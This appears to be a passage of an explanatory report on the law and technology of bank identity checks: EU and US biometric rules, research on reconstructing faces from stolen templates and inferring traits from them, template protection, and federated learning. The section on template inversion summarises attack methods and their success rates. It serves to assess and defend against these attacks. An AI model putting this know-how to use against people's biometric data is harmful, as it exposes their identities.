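In November 2025, the AEPD published a €10 million fine against Aena, the Spanish airport operator, and an order to suspend its face recognition boarding system. The AEPD acted because Aena's data protection impact assessment was incomplete and lacked detail (Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*). The GDPR requires such an assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. A company has to describe the processing, justify why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them.

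According to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025), the authority found that Aena kept far more data than a manual check would need, including biometric data and everything on the passenger's identity document and boarding pass. Aena replied that passengers had volunteered and given informed consent, but consent does not replace the assessment. Aena appealed, calling the fine disproportionate.

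The other two cases are from 2024. In February, the UK's Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure and associated trusts to stop using face and fingerprint recognition to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Staff had no clear way to opt out, and the Commissioner considered identity cards a less intrusive option. The second case concerns Worldcoin, now called World, which photographs people's irises to establish that each account belongs to a different person. This requires one-to-many comparison. In December, Bavaria's regulator ordered the company to give people a proper way to have their data erased and to delete some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. The company appealed.

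### The proposed exception for face checks

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. To make verification easier, it would add an exception to Article 9 for one-to-one checks in which the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, stays under the person's "sole control".

How much this would change depends on the definition of sole control. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, defines it to mean that people decide when and how a company uses their biometric data, and that the company has no technical ability to read the data in decrypted form or use it for anything beyond the comparison. A template stored on the customer's phone would qualify, as would an encrypted template stored at the bank if only the customer held the key. The usual way of opening an account would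 probably not qualify, because the supplier's server computes both templates. The draft would also have companies choose a less intrusive method where one works equally well.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the exception on condition that control stays with the individual, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. They also wanted clearer wording on using less intrusive methods, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. France warned that "any data controller could introduce biometric procedures simply because the technology is available", as Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) reported in April. By June, one government had the opposite complaint. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), it listed the added requirements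 for biometric verification among the reasons it found the package increasingly hard to support as a simplification.

Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cyber-reporting rules. The position retains safeguards for biometric verification, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expected in February. Until then, the bank has to work with the existing Article 9.

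The May text of the package would also limit the breaches that companies must report to their regulator to those likely to cause a high risk to people. A stolen archive of passports would surely meet that threshold, but smaller leaks could be left out of official records, which are already incomplete.

### Device and behaviour records

Whether behavioural data counts as biometric depends on what a bank does with it. If software uses a customer's typing rhythm to recognise them at the next login, the record fits the GDPR's definition of biometric data and Article 9 applies. If the software only detects that someone pasted in a name, Article 9 probably doesn't apply, and the bank can argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing fraud. The bank would have to keep these uses separate, because data collected to detect pasting can also be used to recognise the customer.

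A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, governs reading information from the phone. It generally requires consent unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The Council's October position would add an exemption for access needed to keep the user's device secure. A bank would be unwise to assume that this exemption covers device fingerprinting meant to protect the bank from fraudulent customers.

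Neither law sets a fixed deadline for deleting such records, so the bank has to choose a period and justify it. If device data contributed to an assessment of suspicious activity, the 2027 regulation will require the bank to keep a record of that assessment for five years.

### The risk score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent, and the person can usually demand human review. If the decision relies on biometric data, it also requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A bank that automatically rejects applicants because their faces do not match would have to meet this stricter condition.

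A supplier may be making the decisions even if the bank formally makes them, for example when the bank refuses nearly everyone the supplier marks "Consider". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In 2025, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, which a bare score would not give them.

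For banks, the 2027 anti-money-laundering regulation goes further. It permits automated and AI-assisted decisions but requires meaningful human intervention in any decision to accept or refuse a customer. The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity. The Digital Omnibus is more permissive. Under the May text, the fact that a human could have made a decision would not by itself stop a company from automating it.

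The EU AI Act adds very little to this bank's obligations. The Act's heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes remote biometric identification, but not systems that only confirm a claimed identity. It also includes credit scoring, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. These duties therefore don't apply to the bank's face match, or to its fraud score unless the bank also uses the score to judge creditworthiness.

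A search of all earlier applicants for the same face is harder to classify under the Act. The exclusion for verification does not cover it, because the search does more than confirm a claimed identity. But the Act defines remote identification as happening without the person's active involvement, and an applicant who poses for the selfie without knowing about the search is a borderline case.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to move the start date for areas including biometrics from August 2026 to December 2027 (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council gave final approval at the end of that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*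 (2026)).

### Passing the file to other banks

A bank sees only its own customers, so it has good reasons to share information with other banks. From July 2027, the EU regulation will allow banks to form partnerships that share customer information where this is strictly necessary for checking customers and detecting suspicious activity. They must notify their supervisors and carry out an impact assessment first. A bank may not act against a customer based only on a partner's information, but must make its own assessment of it.

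In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing under certain conditions. In June 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, clarified what banks can share to stop scams, including in real time (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the clarification but asked Congress to put the protection into law. Its caution is understandable, because an agency can revise its guidance much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. The clarification concerns scams and does not in itself give banks a reason to exchange face templates.

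### The same file in Illinois, Texas and Washington

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but a few states regulate biometric data directly. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has produced the most litigation because it lets individuals sue. A company must publish a retention policy, tell people in writing what it collects and obtain a written release. It must destroy biometric data once the purpose for collecting it is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Jumio allows itself three years for biometric data, the same as this outer limit. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery, however many times a company scanned them.

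BIPA covers a "scan of face geometry" but excludes photographs. Onfido, now part of Entrust, relied on that exclusion when a user of the marketplace app OfferUp sued because Onfido had compared his selfie with his driving licence. In *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that face geometry extracted from a photograph can still be a biometric identifier. On that reading, the act covers the face template extracted from an ID photo or selfie, but not the images themselves.

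Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) exempts banks and other financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, along with their affiliates. An independent verification company is not exempt merely because its client is a bank.

Texas requires companies to give notice and get consent to collect biometric identifiers, and to destroy them within a year after the purpose of collection ends. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Since January 2026, the law has exempted AI systems developed or deployed to prevent fraud or identity theft. Verification companies say their products do this, so the exemption may have greatly weakened the law for them.

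Washington permits companies to keep biometric identifiers only as long as reasonably necessary. The kiosk analyst Craig Keefner reads this standard as applying to face geometry, Krebs reported. It may cover less, because the state's 2017 biometric law excludes photographs, videos and "data generated therefrom", which would seem to include a template computed from a selfie. The law also exempts financial institutions covered by Gramm-Leach-Bliley.

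### Duties to scan without duties to delete

None of the three state biometric laws limits how long a company can keep a picture of a driving licence, the kind of record thieves took from IDScan.net. Other laws lead companies to collect more of these pictures. Illinois requires cannabis dispensaries to electronically scan every customer's identity document but sets no retention period for the image, according to Keefner. At least 27 states have passed laws requiring age checks for adult content online, and he argues that these laws do little to stop vendors from keeping the scans indefinitely.

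Arizona's HB 2112 is one of the few exceptions. It forbids those who check ages for adult websites from keeping the information they used. It does not apply at shop counters, so a licence's protection depends on where its owner shows it. The rule is possible because a website needs to know only whether someone is old enough. A bank must be able to reconstruct its identity checks, so a legislature could not simply copy the rule into banking law.

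The GDPR fills more of this gap, since its storage limit covers photographs as well as templates. It already requires controllers to make the protective setting the default. The Council's May text would extend that duty to processors such as Entrust. A supplier whose software keeps everything unless the client changes a setting would then be responsible for that default itself, and could not simply blame the client.

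### When a trained model counts as anonymous

A bank can delete a customer's whole file and still leave traces in a model trained on it. The GDPR applies to the model if it contains personal data, but not to the model's later use if it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board set out the test for anonymity in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide case by case, and a developer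 without documentation will struggle to persuade them. Relevant evidence includes how the developer selected and reduced the training data, which privacy techniques it used, and how the model withstood known attacks. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data does not count as anonymous.

Federated learning does not meet this test by itself, because the test concerns what someone can extract from the finished model, and federated learning changes where the records are during training. Each bank still processes its customers' data when it computes an update, so it needs a legal basis for doing so. In a 2025 paper cited by DIACC, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned against assuming that federated learning solves every problem.

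Whether the updates themselves are personal data may depend on who receives them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, meaning data stripped of direct identifiers, is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the person. A server that receives each bank's individual updates is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that receives only their sum. The Commission had proposed adding a version of this test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the Council's October position keeps the existing definition and instead asks the EDPB to advise on pseudonymisation.

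Differential privacy comes closer to what the opinion requires, because its limit applies to the finished model. The EDPB lists it among the relevant measures but does not say what value of ε, the number that sets the strength of the protection, would be sufficient. A developer who added very little noise could not claim that a model was anonymous just because it was trained with differential privacy. Even strong noise affects only whether the finished model counts as anonymous, and its training remains subject to the GDPR.

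The Digital Omnibus would make that training easier to justify in some cases. According to Rudl, the Council's position confirms that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, subject to a right to object. The May text also contains an exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set incidentally. That exception would not help a company training a face-matching network, because it does not apply where the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose.

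Under Opinion 28/2024, training a model without a valid legal basis can make its later use unlawful too if personal data remains in it. A regulator may order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole model. If the developer shows that the model is anonymous, the earlier violation does not affect its later use, although the regulator can still penalise the training.

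## Experiments on what face templates and behaviour records reveal

A face template is by design a record of one person, whereas a trained model may or may not hold traces of a particular customer. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes storing templates instead of photographs as the mainstream practice. Companies do this partly to protect customers, reasoning that a template is safe to store because it is typically a list of 512 numbers, from which nobody could recognise a face. But software can turn templates back into faces, and researchers have been doing this since at least 2003.

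### How template inversion works

Template inversion means producing a picture of a face from a template. The attacker needs a stolen template and a way to compute templates for other pictures, either a copy of the recognition network that made the stolen one or access to a service that runs the network. The attacker then computes templates for thousands of public photographs and uses each photograph and its template to train a generator, a neural network that turns a template into a picture.

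During training, software runs each generated picture back through the recognition network and compares the new template with the one the generator started from. If E is the recognition network, G the generator and t a template, training raises the similarity

s(E(G(t)), t)

where s is the cosine measure that face matching itself uses. Once the similarity is high for faces the attacker has photographs of, the attacker feeds in the stolen template.

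Early generators produced blurry faces. Newer attacks start from an image generator that already makes realistic faces, and train only a small network that converts a template into input for the generator. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also feeds in numerical descriptions of the eyes, nose and mouth, features that earlier attacks tended to smooth over.

The template holds whatever distinguishes the customer's face from others, which is enough for an impostor or a stalker. It holds little about pose, lighting and expression, because a good recognition network discards these as far as it can. The generator fills them in with plausible details, so the reconstructed image isn't a copy of the customer's selfie.

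### What the attacks achieved

Shen and colleagues trained their generator on 70,000 photographs from Flickr and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people. To make the attack work on templates from an unknown source, they trained five specialist networks, each for a different family of recognition methods. Another network estimates which family a stolen template belongs to and weights the five networks' results accordingly.

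In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), Han, Li and Denzler assumed that the attacker could submit pictures to the target system and get templates back. They trained a small network to translate the target's templates into the type that a public image generator takes as input. They then made five pictures for each of 1,000 people and submitted them to four recognition systems other than the target.

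In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked "privacy-preserving" face recognition systems, in which the customer's phone alters the picture before sending it, removing the detail that people see while keeping the detail that software uses. The attacker is the verification company itself, which follows the rules but tries to see the faces. It runs public photographs through the same alteration, trains a network to recover an ordinary template from an altered picture, and generates a face from that template. They tested three such systems, one of which they had to rebuild because its code was not public, and judged the results with two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon's.

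| Experiment | What the attacker had | Strangers accepted at the threshold | Reconstructed faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Template from a known network (ArcFace) | 1 in 1,000 | 99% against the original photo; 57% against another photo of the same person |
| Shen and colleagues | Template from a network absent from training | 1 in 1,000 | 25–37% against the original photo; 15–17% against another |
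| Han and colleagues | Template, plus the ability to query the network | 1 in 100 | 77–84%, averaged over four other systems |
| Guo and colleagues | Altered picture, plus the alteration tool | 1 in 100,000 on Face++; Amazon's strictest setting | 81.0–99.4% on Face++; 74.9–99.6% on Amazon |

For a bank's customer, the "another photo" figures matter most, because a thief who steals a template from one bank and tries it at a second will be matched against a record made from a different selfie. Against ArcFace, a 2024 attack built for a single network reached 98 percent when Shen and colleagues ran it for comparison, higher than the 57 percent in the table.

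An attack's success depends mostly on whether the attacker knows the recognition network. On templates from networks it had not seen, the 2024 attack did no better than chance, with about one face in 1,000 accepted. Similarly, when Han and colleagues skipped the translation step and fed templates straight into the image generator, the average success rate fell to between 5 and 8 percent. Keeping the network private therefore gives a company some protection, but only until an employee copies the network or an outsider gets an account that returns templates. Even without either, the attack by Shen and colleagues is a quarter to a third as effective.

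Splitting a template between servers, so that one break-in exposes only part of it, gives limited protection. Han and colleagues tested their attack on incomplete templates, with zeros in place of the missing numbers. With less than 30 percent of a template's numbers, the best version of the attack still got 32.5 percent of the faces it produced past one of the test systems.

### From the laboratory to a bank's app

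Some of these tests used loose matching thresholds, which make attacks easier. Han and colleagues used a threshold that accepts one stranger in 100, a hundred times looser than the limit NIST sets for identity checks, and Shen and colleagues used one ten times looser than that limit. Strict thresholds are not a complete defence, though, because Face++ accepted most of the faces Guo and colleagues tested at a setting ten times stricter than NIST's. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence* that earlier research mostly examined moderate thresholds. Their method fooled Amazon's service at the setting Amazon recommends for law enforcement. It needed no stolen template because it worked from the similarity scores the service returned.

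They recommend that services hide such scores, but note that insiders would still see them. Entrust's sample report gives its score to four decimal places, but the report goes to the bank, not the applicant, which limits who could exploit the score.

The larger difference between these experiments and commercial products is liveness detection. Kim and colleagues submitted their pictures directly to the matching software, with no camera or liveness check. To fool a bank's app, an attacker would have to hold a picture up to the camera or inject a video into the software, and would need a moving face if the app asked them to turn their head. Han and colleagues tested their pictures on one anti-spoofing model, which passed them more readily than the blurry pictures produced by older methods. That model dates from 2017, so the result is little evidence of how the commercial liveness products in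 the Homeland Security tests would perform. None of these studies tested an attack on a complete identity check.

The picture quality of verification selfies probably helps attackers. The average success rate of Han and colleagues' attack on one network fell from 84 to 63 percent when the templates came from small, low-resolution photographs. Verification apps reject blurred and badly lit selfies, so their templates should resemble those from the sharper pictures.

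Liveness detection protects only the login. Someone who wants to know whose template they have can generate a face from it and show the face to people or run it through a face-search site. More simply, a thief who has the recognition network can compute templates for photographs on social media and look for the closest match, without generating a face. This ordinary one-to-many search works because the network is designed to produce similar templates from different photographs of the same person.

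### Sex, age and ethnicity

Templates also reveal traits they were not designed to record. A recognition network learns only to tell people apart, but sex, age and ethnicity help it do that, so information about them ends up in the templates. To extract sex, for example, an attacker trains an ordinary classifier on templates of people whose sex is known, then applies it to the stolen ones. Faces that Han and colleagues generated from partial templates could still show a person's sex and race.

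An applicant who never told a bank their ethnicity may have revealed it through the selfie they submitted. The GDPR treats data revealing ethnic origin as a special category of personal data.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, tried to remove such attributes without retraining the recognition network, because retraining would force every customer to enrol again. Their method transforms each template before storage. They trained the transformation against a classifier that predicts the attribute, pushing the classifier towards total uncertainty while keeping templates of the same person similar. To test the method, they trained four new kinds of attacker on the transformed templates and reported the results of the most successful one.

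After the transformation, the best attacker could tell men from women at most 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the system recognised only 82.4 percent of genuine pairs on a difficult set of photographs. The best earlier method recognised 76.7 percent at the same level of protection. Bank selfies are easier to match than those photographs, so a bank would probably reject fewer genuine applicants, but rejecting 18 in 100 would make the system useless to it.

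Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that a template R identifies a person Y, and that Y determines an attribute C such as the sex recorded for them. Then R also determines C. In the notation of information theory, the uncertainty left about the attribute once someone has the template is

H(C | R) = 0

whereas a template that revealed nothing about the attribute would leave all of the original uncertainty, H(C), which is greater than zero. No template can both identify people perfectly and hide their sex. In practical terms, if an attacker already has a labelled template of someone, matching it with the protected one reveals the label. Removal protects only people whom the attacker doesn't already know.

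Öztürk and colleagues also found that a classifier trained afterwards could still predict the attribute even when the classifier used in training was reduced to guessing. A vendor that reports only that its own classifier failed therefore hasn't shown that the information is gone. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025), researchers inferred attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity even from hashed templates, which are supposed to be irreversible, unless the templates were encrypted first.

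### Typing, touch and movement

Behavioural data contains no picture to reconstruct, so the main privacy question is whether a record of someone's typing or swiping identifies them later, perhaps on a different service. Rantahalvari and colleagues could tell people apart by how a phone moved, but only within a single session. Older research on touch suggests that people's habits change over time, but not enough within a week to prevent identification. In *Touchalytics*, Frank, Biedert and colleagues (2013) recorded 41 people scrolling and swiping on phones and computed 30 measurements from each stroke, such as its speed and direction. The median equal error rate was 0 percent within one session, 2 to 3 percent between sessions, and below 4 percent a week later.

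The evidence on typing covers far more people. *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2021) used keystroke timings from 168,000 people on physical keyboards and 60,000 on touchscreens. Its network compared samples of about 50 keystrokes with five earlier samples from each person. The equal error rate was 2.2 percent on physical keyboards and 9.2 percent on touchscreens, which most people would use to open a bank account.

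These error rates are low enough for re-authentication but too high for a reliable search of a large population. At 2.2 percent, a search of 100,000 typists would return about 2,200 strangers along with the right person. A company that also knows the person's city and phone model could often narrow that list to very few people. An account application might contain only one or two samples of the length that TypeNet used, and autofill may supply some of that text, so performance in a bank's app would be worse than in the tests.

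Typing can also reveal illness. Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2016), in *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease*, measured how long 42 people in the early stages of the disease and 43 people without it held down each key. The resulting score had an area under the curve of 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen patient would score higher than a randomly chosen healthy participant 81 percent of the time. The score is far from a diagnosis, and the sample was small. The participants typed for much longer than a form requires, and arthritis or an unfamiliar keyboard might also change how someone types. But fraud detection uses the same raw data, the times at which keys go down and up. A company that keeps these timings, rather than only the result "typed normally", can run a better test on them in ten years.

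### Three goals for protecting a template

A website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled version that software can compute from the password but not reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes the typed password and checks that the two hashes are identical. This fails for faces, because no two selfies give exactly the same template and an ordinary hash changes completely when its input changes slightly. Template protection therefore has to hide the template and still allow an approximate comparison.

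Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *IDFace*, list the three requirements of ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric data:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can recover the original template, and so the face, from the protected one.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell that protected templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Renewability**, which they call revocability: a company can cancel a protected template and issue a different one for the same face.

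The "privacy-preserving" systems that Guo and colleagues broke had no secret key, so anyone with the alteration tool could learn to undo its effect. The researchers cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The next two kinds of protection both use keys, in different ways.

### PolyProtect

PolyProtect, first published in 2022 by researchers at the Idiap institute in Switzerland, transforms a template with a formula that differs for each person. It takes five numbers from the template at a time, v₁ to v₅, and turns them into one:

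p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

The key consists of the five coefficients c, which are whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents e, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. The software repeats the calculation along the template, usually reusing some numbers from the previous group of five. If each group shares three numbers with the one before it, 512 numbers become 255.

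In theory, an attacker who knows the key can't work out the exact template, because they have 255 equations with 512 unknowns, and infinitely many templates would satisfy them. But they only need a template close enough to pass as the same person. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, tested whether a standard optimisation program could find one. The program starts with a guess, applies the formula, and adjusts the guess until the result points in the same direction as the stolen protected template. The researchers assumed that the attacker had both the key and the protected template, and counted an inversion as successful if the recovered template matched the original at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 1,000.

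With random keys, the program inverted between 68.5 and 100 percent of templates, depending on the data and settings. An earlier evaluation of PolyProtect used a weaker attack, which tried to match distances as well as direction. In this field, "irreversible" means that the best attack tried so far has failed, and a better one may succeed.

Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues lowered the inversion rate to between 0 and 4.4 percent by screening the keys. Their software draws a random key, tries to invert the template it produces, and discards the key if the attempt succeeds or comes close. It repeats this until it finds a key that resists inversion.

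The remedy reduces accuracy and takes time. The most relevant results for a bank come from a set of videos that 70 people recorded with phones. At NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000, the system rejected 0.3 percent of genuine comparisons with random keys, but selected keys raised this to 1.5 percent with one recognition network and 2.8 percent with another, both above NIST's maximum of 1 percent. On near-infrared videos recorded in cars, the figures were 10.4 and 13.7 percent. The search for a good key took 25 to 31 minutes per person at the settings the researchers recommend. A company has to do this only once for each customer, but a million customers would require roughly 50 years of computing, which could be divided among many machines.

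Han and colleagues had mixed success with a different kind of attack, which trained their translation network directly on protected templates instead of solving the equations. Against PolyProtect, their best version got 50 percent of its faces past one recognition system but only 6 to 15 percent past the other three, even at their loose threshold. Against another method, MLP-Hash, 55 to 82 percent of faces passed, but they had given everyone in that test the same key, which makes the attacker's task easier.

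However, banks have a reason to use the same key for every customer. If each customer has a different key, two protected templates of the same face look unrelated, so a search for one person enrolled under two names finds nothing. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) studied a shared key for distributing humanitarian aid, where organisations want to know whether someone has registered twice. The optimisation program inverted 91 to 100 percent of templates with random shared keys, and between 0.1 and 10.1 percent with carefully selected ones, depending on how they were chosen. A carefully selected shared key can therefore make templates reasonably hard to reverse, but it gives up unlinkability within the database, because the search relies on linking templates. A service like Entrust's Known Faces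 has the same trade-off.

### Matching without decrypting

The alternative is to encrypt templates and never decrypt them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the originals. The cosine similarity of two templates of length one is a sum of products, so it can be computed this way, but multiplying encrypted numbers is slow. Earlier systems were often hundreds of times slower than unprotected ones.

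IDFace avoids most of the multiplication by simplifying the templates. It changes the numbers furthest from zero in each template to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, so comparing two templates takes only additions and subtractions. The system also packs many templates into each encrypted block. In tests, it searched a million encrypted templates in 126 to 753 milliseconds, which is 2 to 12 times as long as an unprotected search. The researchers reported a loss of accuracy of under 1 percent on standard sets of photographs. A bank that only verifies customers needs one comparison per check, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle.

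Its security depends on keeping the secret key on a separate server. The main server holds the encrypted templates and computes encrypted scores, and the key server decrypts the scores and reports which identity, if any, passed the threshold. A thief who copies only the main database gets nothing usable. A thief who gets into both servers can decrypt every stored template, but only in its simplified form of 1s, −1s and 0s. These simplified templates still match the right faces, so an attacker could probably train a generator to reconstruct faces from them. The main server also handles each new template unencrypted when someone presents their face, so an intruder who stays there for months, as one did at IDScan.net, can collect the full templates of people as they come in, though the stored ones remain safe.

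Homomorphic encryption looks like a better choice than PolyProtect for a bank, which can afford a second server and staff to guard it. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected it for aid distribution because of how much computation it needs and because nobody could guarantee a safe place for the key in a volatile setting. A bank can also avoid a central store by matching the face on the customer's own phone.

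### Why a stolen face is not like a stolen password

People can't change their face after a leak or use a different one for each service, as they can with passwords. Resetting leaked passwords makes the stolen list lose most of its value, and using a different password for each service keeps a leak at one from affecting the others. People show the same face to every bank, border guard and friend who photographs them. Identity checks rely on liveness detection because faces aren't secret.

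Renewable templates offer some of the protection of a password reset. If a thief copies a bank's PolyProtected templates, the bank can give each customer a new key and compute a new template, and the stolen one will usually stop matching. In the aid-distribution study, protected templates of the same face made with different random keys failed to match about 90 percent of the time. About one pair in ten still matched, so a thief with both the old and new databases could link some customers. To compute the new templates, the bank must ask customers for another selfie or use the original if it kept it.

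Renewing a stolen template doesn't protect a customer whose face the thief has already reconstructed from it. The new template must match the customer's real face, so a good enough copy of that face will match it too. Renewal therefore protects customers only to the extent that templates are hard to invert, and the bank may never learn whether someone inverted the old one before the reset.

The photographs stored with the templates are a bigger weakness. European banks have to keep document images, and thieves who obtain them do not need template inversion. Template protection would not make the faces in those images replaceable.

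## What federated learning and differential privacy guarantee

Template protection covers faces that a company stores for matching, but companies also train models on customers' images and records. Training on data from several banks usually exposes a model to more kinds of fraud than training on data from one. Federated learning and differential privacy both offer mathematically precise guarantees for this kind of training, so it is possible to work out what they don't cover.

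### How banks average a model

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people typed and photographed on their phones without uploading any of it. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works the same way if the participants are banks. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

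1. A central server picks random starting weights.
2. The server sends the current weights to every bank, or to a random selection if there are many participants.
3. Each bank trains the model on its own records. It takes a small batch and computes the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the model's errors. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the errors. It goes through all its records this way, once or several times.
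4. Each bank sends its new weights to the server and keeps its records.
5. The server averages the weights, counting each bank in proportion to its number of records.
6. The server sends out the averaged weights, and the next round begins.

If bank *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* records in total and arrives at the weight *w*ₖ, the shared weight is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Suppose Bank A has 300,000 records and arrives at 0.2 for some weight, while Bank B has 100,000 records and arrives at 0.6. The server computes

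w = (300,000 × 0.2 + 100,000 × 0.6) / 400,000 = 0.3

A plain average would be 0.4, but the result is closer to Bank A's value because Bank A has three times as many records. The server repeats this for every weight in the model, and there may be millions.

If each bank takes one step per round, using all its records, the average is exactly what the banks would have got by pooling their data. Taking many steps before averaging needs far fewer rounds of communication (10 to 100 times fewer in the Google experiments), but the result is only an approximation and can be much worse. When McMahan and colleagues trained two models to read handwritten digits, each on different examples and from a different random start, the average performed poorly. When both started from the same weights, the average did better on the full dataset than either model alone. This is why every bank begins each round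 with the same weights. The method also worked on uneven data in their tests, although banks with very different customers will still move the weights in different directions.

### Splits by customer and by field

Federated averaging requires every participant to train the same model, so they must hold the same fields about different people, an arrangement called a horizontal split. Two banks that each have selfies and document photos of their own applicants are an example. In a vertical split, organisations hold different fields about the same people, as when a bank has an applicant's passport details and a mobile operator knows how long the applicant has had their phone number. Neither could train the whole model alone, so they have no matching sets of weights to average.

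Payment data can be split by both customer and field. *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a payment network, which sees transactions, and its member banks, which know their customers' addresses and whether they consider an account suspicious. The network and each bank first compare customer details using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. For each transaction, the bank then sends a third party a random identifier and two yes-or-no values, which record whether the customer's details agree and whether the account has a suspicion flag. The network and the third party train decision trees together by exchanging encrypted gradients. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, and each side keeps the questions about its own fields, so they must cooperate on every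 new prediction. Federated averaging, by contrast, leaves each bank with a complete model.

The Starlit researchers also proved what each party can learn during the protocol, assuming that everyone follows it. The banks learn which of their customers appear in the network's data. The third party can count the transactions between any two banks. It also receives the flags, so each bank adds noise to them first.

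### What an update can reveal

In federated averaging, each bank keeps its own raw records, so there is no central pool for a thief to copy, but each bank's archive is as exposed as before. The bank sends out an update, either its new model weights or the change in them, computed from its customers' records. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the records behind it and generally contains much less.

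Model updates contain much less information than the raw data, but they can still reveal private details. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with one weight for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient for a word is zero unless the user typed that word, so the non-zero gradients show which words the user typed. A fraud model with one weight per merchant would leak information in the same way. If a bank's update changes the weight for a small clinic, it reveals that one of the bank's customers paid there. *Federated Learning Architecture* (Karatas, Ertug and colleagues, 2026) also warns that attackers can analyse updates to reconstruct local data, and researchers have tried this in experiments.

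### How the masks cancel

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only that sum. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and arithmetic wraps around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock. A and B agree on the number 61, A and C on 27, and B and C on 88.

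| Bank | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 61 + 27 | 92 |
| B | 7 | − 61 + 88 | 34 |
| C | 2 | − 27 − 88 | 87 (−113, wrapped around) |

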